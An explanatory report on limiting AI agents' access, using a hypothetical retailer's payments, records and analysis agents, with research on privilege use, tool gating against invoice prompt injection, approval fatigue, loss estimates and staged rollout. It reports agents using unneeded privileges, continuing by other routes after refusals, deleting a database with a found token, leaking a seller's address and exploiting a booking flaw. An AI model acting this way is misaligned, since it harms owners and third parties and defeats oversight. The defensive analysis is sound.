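- +1 for completing the task with lower-privilege tools only.
- +0.3 for trying all the lower-privilege tools before using a higher-privilege one.
- −1 for using a higher-privilege tool before that.

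After training, Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary privilege use fell from 64.9% to 27%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. The other two models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. However, the narrow tools in training failed once and then worked, just as they do in ToolPrivBench. The models may have learned only to retry a failed tool, which won't help if, for example, a bank's system is down for an hour.

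Ordinary safety training is no substitute for training agents to use only the access they need. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessary privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing the narrower of two permitted tools. A retailer using a ready-made model usually can't retrain it, but can switch to a better-trained one.

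#### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose software that decides before every step which tools the model can see. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, needs a short contract for each tool. The payments agent's contracts could include these:

| Tool | Facts it needs | Fact it adds | Risk | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
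| `read_invoice` | `invoice_id` | `invoice_details` | Low | None |
| `confirm_payment` | `invoice_details` | `payment_confirmed` | Low | None |
| `pay_supplier` | `invoice_details` | `supplier_paid` | High | `payment_confirmed` |
| `issue_refund` | `order_details` | `refund_sent` | High | `refund_confirmed` |

The retailer has added `confirm_payment`, in which ordinary code compares the invoice with the original order and the supplier list. The software keeps track of the facts established so far and follows this procedure:

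```text
1. If the facts include the goal, show no tools.
2. Find the lowest-scoring chain of tools that leads to the goal.
3. Select the tools in that chain that can run now.
4. Remove any medium- or high-risk tool that lacks authorisation.
5. If nothing is left, show the lowest-risk trusted tool that can
   supply the missing authorisation.
6. If there is no such tool, show no risky tool and ask a person.
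```

Suppose the agent has to pay a £450 invoice for boxes, so the goal is `supplier_paid`:

| Latest fact | Next tool in the chain | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice_id` | `read_invoice` | `read_invoice` |
| `invoice_details` | `pay_supplier`, which lacks authorisation | `confirm_payment` |
| `payment_confirmed` | `pay_supplier` | `pay_supplier` |
| `supplier_paid` | None | No tools |

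If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, the model can call only `confirm_payment` when it reads that instruction. It never gets access to `issue_refund`, because paying a supplier doesn't require it.

The score in the second line of the procedure makes the software prefer safer routes:

```text
score = number of tools + λ × total risk
        (low = 0, medium = 1, high = 4)
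```

The retailer chooses λ according to how much it wants to avoid risk. Suppose the agent could also schedule the payment for the next day. That is only a medium risk because a clerk can cancel it, but the agent has to look up a payment date first. Apart from the confirmation that both routes need, paying now takes two tools and scores 2 + 4λ, while scheduling takes three and scores 3 + λ. If λ is 0, paying now scores lower, so the software chooses it. If λ is 2, the scores are 10 and 5, so it schedules the payment.

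Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools. In place of a language model, they used a simple program that obeyed an injected instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool:

| Tools shown | Tasks completed | Risky tools visible per step | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's wording | 100% | 2.66 | 100% |
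| Those that can run now | 100% | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next in the chain, ignoring risk | 100% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0% |

With λ at 0.5, the software chose some short, risky routes and then blocked them because they weren't authorised, so those tasks failed. With seven real models and λ at 2, the rate of successful injections again fell to zero, from 25% when models were shown the next tool regardless of risk. The models completed every task that needed an authorised risky action, and processed about 17% more text.

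The zero follows from the design, because a model can't use a tool that the software refuses to run. This is an advantage over a prompt, but the zero doesn't show how well the method would work with badly written contracts. The results also don't show that all seven models are equally easy to trick. A quarter of the attacked tasks exposed the dangerous tool too early, and where possible the test forced the model to call a tool, which left it little chance to refuse.

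The gate controls when `pay_supplier` appears to the payments agent, but not what the model enters. An injection could still change £450 to £4,500 after the confirmation, and Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't prevent this kind of attack. The retailer should therefore tie each confirmation to one supplier and amount. In the published method, facts also stay in the record once the software adds them, so if the agent paid several invoices in one task, the first confirmation would authorise them all.

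The confirmation also has to come from a source that outsiders can't influence. If `read_invoice` could add `payment_confirmed` because the invoice contains the word "approved", an attacker could open the gate. Iyer and Babu report that their defence fails in such cases. The method also does little for the analysis agent, which needs `run_code` for every task.

#### Checks outside the model

Li and colleagues conclude from FORTIS that a company can't rely on a model to enforce limits that it only reads. Other software can instead decide whether each request goes ahead. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system in which the model proposes actions, and the host program authorises them under its permission rules and records what happened. The paper doesn't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

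The retailer already has simple checks of this kind, such as the database's limit on columns and the bank's daily cap. These work however badly the model behaves, but they cover only the cases someone anticipated. A second model can judge the rest. Tang and colleagues used the same model in a separate role to review each proposed action, based on a short summary of the situation. This raised GPT-4o's share of safe behaviour to 72.3%, compared with 53.6% for the safety prompt. The reviewer only had to spot the risk, while the agent was also trying to finish a task.

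Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intention is unclear, and may sometimes block harmless ones.

An agent may keep trying after a person refuses its request. A software developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but it continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit. Blocking `pay_supplier` for a suspicious account is therefore not enough if the agent also has a browser, because it could try to make the payment there. The bank should block the account as well.

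#### Human approval

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic also tested people with dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax, they caught 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits Adam and colleagues' concern that people tire of prompts, but Anthropic sells the product that the classifier improves, so an independent test would be welcome. If people also reviewed the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and caught them at the same overall rate, they would stop only about 16 more.

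People judge requests better when they see fewer of them. In the randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions step by step allowed 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. That is a poor result for a safeguard, but much better than in Anthropic's test. Another group wrote permission rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval did, so writing a policy once doesn't easily replace the prompts.

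The content of the approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file could contain any code.

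*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the number of prompts:

- **Approving a plan** replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them, though some may just want a different design.
- **Approving sandboxed actions automatically** works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.
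- **Always allowing a type of action** saves the most effort but gradually widens what the agent can do unchecked.
- **Screening by risk** asks only about actions that look dangerous. In May, the paper found no product that used it, but Claude Code's classifier now seems to come close.

Screening suits the payments agent because its risks are fairly easy to describe. A clerk who spends 20 seconds on each of 200 daily payments will barely look at them, and the work will still take 67 minutes. If the software automatically pays invoices that match an order from a known supplier, and only ten payments need approval, the clerk can spend five minutes on each and finish in 50 minutes.

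The clerk also needs to see how each request relates to earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a proposed action to the agent's history and shows their combined effect. In the email attack on the records agent, such a screen could show that the next message would send out the details of every customer in Leeds.

A company can measure whether its approvals still work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent has more autonomy than company policy states if people approve its requests as a formality. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal, and testing them with incorrect proposals that the software blocks before they take effect. The retailer could include a duplicate invoice each week as a test. If the clerk caught only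 two out of ten, the approval step would contribute about 20% to *d*, the share of failures caught in time, instead of the 90% the retailer might have assumed.

### Can anyone read an agent's risk off its tool list?

An agent's tools limit the harm it can do, and its model affects how likely that harm is. Suppose the payments agent makes 10,000 payments a year and `pay_supplier` times out for 1% of them. The retailer has also left the agent a browser logged in to the bank as the finance manager. If the ToolPrivBench rates applied here, Qwen3-8B would use the manager's login about 65 times a year and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about three times. Removing the login would bring both numbers to zero.

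The choice of model therefore makes a 25-fold difference in this example, which the tool list doesn't show. But a single use of the manager's login could cost the retailer the same amount with either model. The retailer can make that loss less likely by choosing the better model, or rule it out by removing the login.

A list of tool names doesn't show even the maximum loss an agent could cause. `pay_supplier` could be limited to known accounts and £500 a day, or it could pay anyone any amount. An assessor needs to know the tools' permissions, credentials and caps, and whether the surrounding software ever pauses for approval. *Overeager Coding Agents* tested four products with six underlying models. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that summarises the results, OpenHands, which requires approval before continuing, took far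 fewer unrequested actions than more permissive products such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

The main objection to starting a risk assessment from an agent's tools is that more capable models find more uses for the same tools. A new model doesn't enlarge the set of possible actions, but nobody knows the whole set for a complicated system, and a company may have based its estimate on what older models managed to do. The controls that OpenAI's models got past in July were flawed before the models found a way past them, so an assessment that assumed the controls worked would have been wrong from the start.

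How much this matters depends on the tool. A more capable model could refund the wrong orders with `issue_refund`, but it couldn't send the money to a new account, because the tool pays only the original card. With `run_code` and an open network, it has far more room to find something the retailer overlooked. So a description of tools and permissions is a much more reliable guide to the worst case for a narrow tool like `issue_refund` than for a general one like `run_code`.

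More capable models aren't consistently more or less restrained. The two small 8B models did worst on ToolPrivBench. On FORTIS, Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini. In OverAct, the newer DeepSeek-v4-Pro called 2.39 times as many tools as necessary, compared with 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3, although the older model missed more of the tools it needed.

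These tests measured which of the available tools a model picked, not whether it could invent a harmful combination of them, so none directly answers the objection. Before changing models, the retailer could run the new one for a week on a copy of its systems, with the same tools and a few deliberate timeouts, and look for any sequence of actions that the old model never took.

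## How do the three kinds of access compare in one company?

The retailer's three agents run on the same model, so most of the difference in risk between them comes from their access. The analysis agent works in a closed sandbox on order data without personal details. The records agent can change three fields in a customer's record, and the payments agent can refund customers and pay existing suppliers.

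| | Analysis agent | Records agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems reached | A closed sandbox with a copy of the orders | The support inbox and the live customer database | Orders, invoices, the card processor and the bank |
| Read or write | Reads the copy, writes only its own output | Reads messages and records, changes records | Reads orders and invoices, sends money |
| Reversibility | The retailer can make a new copy, but can't always undo a decision based on a wrong answer | The retailer can restore old values it has kept, but can't recall a parcel or a leaked email | The retailer can cancel a scheduled payment, but after that it needs the recipient or a bank to cooperate |
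| Time to notice an error | Seconds if the script crashes, perhaps never if the answer is plausible | Minutes if the customer gets a message about the change, otherwise days or longer | A day if someone compares payments with orders daily |
| Who is harmed | The retailer | Customers, then the retailer | Mainly the retailer |
| Can the retailer cap losses? | It can cap computing costs but not the cost of bad decisions | It can cap the number of records changed but not the harm from each | It can cap the amount of money |

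How the agents rank depends on the row. Wrong payments are the hardest errors to reverse but the easiest to find, because the bank lists every payment, while nobody sends the retailer a list of wrong addresses or misleading charts.

The records agent is the most likely to hurt people outside the company, and some of that harm never appears in the retailer's accounts. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports an example from Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, in which an agent handling a marketplace sale gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. This could put the seller in danger even if the company behind the agent lost nothing. The figures below cover only the retailer's own losses, so they understate the case for restricting the records agent.

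### Expected losses

Suppose each agent performs 100,000 actions a year and 0.1% of them fail. Every input in this table is an assumption, and the expected loss follows from the formula given earlier:

| | Analysis agent | Records agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share caught or undone in time | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Failures that remain | 1 | 20 | 50 |
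| Average cost of each | £50 | £200 | £120 |
| **Expected loss a year** | **£50** | **£4,000** | **£6,000** |

The example assumes that most faulty scripts crash or give absurd answers, that the retailer can repair most wrong records, and that half of all wrong payments are gone for good. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Analysis agent | Records agent | Payments agent |
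|---|---|---|---|
| None | £50 | £4,000 | £6,000 |
| 1% of actions fail instead of 0.1% | £500 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| The retailer catches only 60% of the records agent's failures | £50 | £8,000 | £6,000 |
| The payments agent performs only 10,000 actions a year | £50 | £4,000 | £600 |
| The analysis agent's one remaining failure costs £12,000 | £12,000 | £4,000 | £6,000 |

Changing the failure rate affects all three agents equally, so it alters the amounts but not the order. The other changes all alter the order. The records and payments agents tie if the retailer catches 70% of the records agent's failures instead of 80%. Without measurements, the retailer has little reason to call either agent more expensive.

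The last row uses the earlier kettle example, in which a manager dropped a profitable product because of a wrong return rate. The analysis agent's £50 is the least reliable figure in the table because it depends on a single failure. If failures are independent, about 37% of years will have no uncaught failure.

### Maximum losses

Suppose the retailer has 200,000 customers and each wrong record costs £5 to put right. Suppose also that a faulty payments agent issues one £120 refund every second and runs for an hour before anyone stops it. The maximum losses with and without limits are:

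```text
Records, one bulk edit:       200,000 × £5         = £1,000,000
Records, 50 an hour, noticed
  after eight hours:          50 × 8 × £5          = £2,000
Payments, no cap:             3,600 × £120         = £432,000
Payments, £2,000 daily cap,
  noticed the same day:                              £2,000
```

Reaching the first figure requires a tool or login that can change many records with one command. `update_customer` changes one record per call, so an agent making one call a second would change 28,800 records in eight hours, which would cost £144,000.

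These calculations don't include the failure rate or the share of failures caught. If the retailer switched to a model that failed a tenth as often, the records agent's expected loss would fall from £4,000 to £400, but one bulk edit could still cost £1,000,000. The limits affect the worst case far more than any plausible improvement in the model would.

The £2,000 figure for payments is more reliable than the other £2,000 figure, because the payments cap is set as an amount of money and holds whatever the agent does, as long as the bank or card processor enforces it. The main exception is a fault that starts at 11 p.m. and continues into the next morning, which could use up two days' caps and cost £4,000.

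The records limit caps how many records the agent can change, so the maximum loss in pounds depends on the assumed cost of £5 per wrong record. That is much less than the £200 in the expected-loss table because it assumes that staff find the faulty run and restore the old values together, before many parcels have gone astray. If each of the 400 records cost £200 instead, the loss would be £80,000. If nobody noticed for eight days, as with the lamp sent to York, the agent could change 9,600 records, and the loss would be £48,000 even at £5 each. The limit still helps in all these cases. Over eight hours it reduces wrong records from 200,000 to 400, which divides the loss by 500 whatever a wrong record costs.

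Limits can also interfere with ordinary work. An agent that performs 100,000 actions a year averages about 274 a day. The limit of 50 records an hour is more than enough if the records agent works around the clock, but only just enough if all its work arrives during 2,000 office hours a year. The £2,000 cap is tighter, covering only 16 refunds a day at £120 each. That may be enough if most of the payments agent's actions are looking up orders and invoices. If every action were a refund, the retailer would need a cap of about £33,000 a day, and its maximum loss would rise accordingly.

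### When the usual order reverses

The analysis agent looks safe in these calculations because its sandbox is closed. Suppose a developer gives the sandbox network access and leaves a password in it for an account that can edit the live customer database. A script could then change all 200,000 records with one command. The analysis agent's maximum loss would be £1,000,000, the same as for a records agent with a bulk tool and 500 times as much as for one limited to 50 records an hour. A limit enforced by the software behind `update_customer` wouldn't stop the script, because the script logs in to the database directly. The script could also send the customer list to an outsider, a loss the £1,000,000 doesn't include.

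Something similar happened at PocketOS, the car rental software company whose agent found a powerful access token. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which relies on the founder's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a version of the system meant for testing. An assessor who looked only at the task would probably have rated the agent low-risk. To see the risk, the assessor would have had to check which credentials the agent could reach and what the hosting company would do with a request that used them. The hosting company no longer deletes data immediately, so the same agent with the same token would be less dangerous today.

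According to a case study in version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval by default but has to ask before it edits files, runs shell commands or sends network requests. Users and organisations can adjust these settings for each project, even when the agent and its tools are the same. Tencent suggests that a prototype with no production credentials may justify looser rules for routine edits, while a project with access to secrets, live systems or deployment tools needs stricter approval.

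That distinction is right, but it depends on someone classifying the project correctly. A programmer who is tired of approval prompts has a reason to call a project low-risk, and someone can later add a production password to a prototype. Because CodeBuddy can read without approval, it could come across such a password, though it would normally need approval to run a command that used it.

Tencent tries to make those approvals easier with plain-language explanations. In one example, a command saves a compressed copy of an entire database, and CodeBuddy describes it as read-only. The command doesn't change the original database, but it does create a new file containing all the data. If the retailer's customer database were copied this way, customer data could leak from either the original or the copy.

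The order can also reverse in the other direction, because some write access is fairly harmless. Suppose the retailer lets the records agent change only one field, the language in which a customer receives emails, and keeps the old values. If a wrong setting costs 10p to correct, 400 errors would cost £40, less than the £70 for a thousand runs of a failing script in the earlier example. Even if the agent changed the field for every customer, the loss would be £20,000, a fiftieth of the loss from the original bulk edit. But the retailer should first check which other programs read the field. If the website also uses it to choose a currency, a wrong value could change the price a customer pays.

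### From a test copy to live records

The retailer doesn't have to guess all these inputs before it gives an agent any access. It can widen the access in steps and use each step to replace some of its assumptions with measurements. For the records agent, the steps could be:

| Step | What the agent can do | What the retailer can measure | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Change records in a copy of the database | Whether it uses the right tools and stays within its limits | It fails every attempt at a forbidden action and makes no serious errors in repeated runs |
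| Drafts | Propose changes for an employee to approve | The failure rate on real requests | Errors are rare, and none would be both serious and hard to notice |
| Capped writes | Change up to 50 live records an hour | The share of errors that staff catch, and how long they take | Staff find and reverse planted errors within the eight hours assumed |
| Wider writes | Change more records an hour, or more fields | Whether the extra access saves enough work | The retailer reviews each increase separately |

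IMDA recommends that companies control a rollout through the agent's users, its tools and the systems it can reach. The framework's most detailed example is Singapore's GovTech, which introduced the coding agents Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, GovTech limited all three:

- Only its own employees could use the agents, because it could train this smaller group.
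- The agents could use their built-in tools but couldn't connect to any MCP servers.
- They could work only on systems that weren't critical infrastructure and gave access to less data.

Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and tried out a way for developers to connect to approved MCP servers from a sandbox. It also had people attack the new safeguards to test them. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. GovTech's own developers get MCP connections first, starting with one to the design program Figma, and the rest of the government gets them later.

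This order gives GovTech a better chance of telling whether users or tools caused a problem, because it starts its newest users on the most familiar tools and tries new tools with its most experienced users. IMDA doesn't mention this advantage. The retailer could do the same by not adding a new field to its records agent in the same week that a new support team starts using it.

GovTech also loosened some controls after the first phase. It let users run some commands in a sandbox without asking for approval each time, and it simplified the setup for MCP connections. The case study doesn't report how often the agents made mistakes or what result would have delayed the second phase. It is therefore a good model for the order of the steps but provides no evidence that they prevented harm.

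#### What a test copy doesn't reveal

A test copy can show whether the limits work. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Knovel used seven accounts with access to different parts of the business, such as property or finance. It asked increasingly indirect questions about areas each account wasn't supposed to see, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The retailer could test the records agent in the same way, by having one invented customer ask for details of another's orders.

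The tester should check every action as well as the final result. IMDA recommends the same in its new guide to testing agents, announced on 14 October 2026, according to AsiaOne. In another of Ng's examples, an agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove somebody else from a waiting list. A test that checked only the user's place in the queue might have counted this as a success.

A copy is less useful for testing how an agent copes with real conditions. Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One test used real chatbots, some of which were in staging environments, so the agent had to deal with slow pages, errors and usage limits. It also had trouble reproducing long replies accurately because it worked from screenshots. A simple imitation of a chatbot that gave quick, short answers would probably have hidden these problems.

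The retailer's test copy has similar gaps. No employee edits a record while the agent is working on it, and no attacker writes to the support inbox. No real parcel goes to a wrong address, so no customer complains, and the copy can't show how long an error would go unnoticed. That time is one of the biggest factors in the maximum loss. Making the copy more realistic helps, but IMDA warns companies to weigh this against the risk of giving an agent access to real systems too early. The PocketOS agent was in a staging environment, but it could reach a token that also worked on the live system.

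#### What drafts can prove

With drafts, the agent handles real customer messages, but an employee decides whether each change takes effect. The retailer can now measure the agent's failure rate. If it assumes that failures are independent, 3,000 correct drafts in a row would make it about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, because an agent with a 0.1% failure rate would make no errors in 3,000 drafts only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

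An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% will therefore probably make a few mistakes in such a test, and the retailer should check what kind they are. Three misspelled street names might be acceptable, but one email address changed at an attacker's request would be a reason to keep limiting the agent to drafts.

Checking also takes time. If an employee needs two minutes for each draft, a day's 274 drafts would take about nine hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person, and slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers when the load exceeds that limit. At 150 drafts a day, the employee would spend five hours a day on reviews, and the retailer would need 20 days to reach 3,000 drafts. The retailer should also plant some wrong drafts to see whether the employee catches them, because a clean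 record means little if the employee misses half of the errors.

Some agents should stay at this step. OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses agents to draft memos about where private clients' wealth came from, and its employees check the documents and approve the result. According to IMDA's case study, the agents make no decisions. That seems sensible when cases differ and a mistake could break the law, because even a long record of correct memos wouldn't show that the next one is right.

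Many companies seem to supervise their agents closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth interviews, concluded that developers make agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than through better algorithms. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises those findings, reports that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. These figures are from 2025, and some companies may have allowed longer runs since then because models have improved.

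#### Raising the cap

With capped writes, the retailer can test how quickly it notices errors. An employee could plant a few wrong addresses in test accounts one night and time how long the rest of the staff take to find and reverse them. If they took 24 hours instead of eight, the agent could change 1,200 records in that time, and the maximum loss would be £6,000 instead of £2,000. The retailer should then improve its alerts or lower the limit before considering a higher one.

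The payments agent can follow the same steps, with a payment processor's test mode in place of the copy. The retailer might let it refund customers first and pay existing suppliers later, but never let it add new recipients. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, sets the cap more precisely. Each month, its head of human resources authorises a payroll agent to send a bank transfer of up to the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorisation, according to IMDA's case study.

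The retailer could likewise base each day's refund cap on the value of the returns that have reached the warehouse. If ten parcels worth £1,100 in total arrive, the agent has no reason to refund £2,000. A cap on the total still doesn't ensure each customer gets the right amount.

Suppose the retailer is considering raising a fixed cap from £2,000 to £5,000 a day, which would let the agent issue 25 more refunds of £120. If each refund takes a clerk three minutes and the clerk costs £20 an hour, the change would save £25 a day, or about £9,100 a year. Under the assumptions above, ordinary mistakes in the extra refunds would cost about £550 a year, and a serious incident could cost up to £3,000 more than before. The higher cap would save money overall unless the retailer expected about three or more such incidents a year. By the same calculation, a shop that issues only a few refunds a day would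 be better off with a lower cap, because the agent would save the clerk hardly any time.

A company can also put off the last step. Dayos bars its IT agent from the riskiest requests but plans to reconsider specific ones once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been proven in live environments.

Sometimes the retailer will have to go back a step. IMDA lists new models and modified tools among the changes that should trigger a review, with lighter checks for minor changes such as small prompt edits. After a small edit, repeating the tests on the copy is probably enough. After a model change, the records agent should go back to writing drafts, because the 3,000 correct drafts came from the old model.
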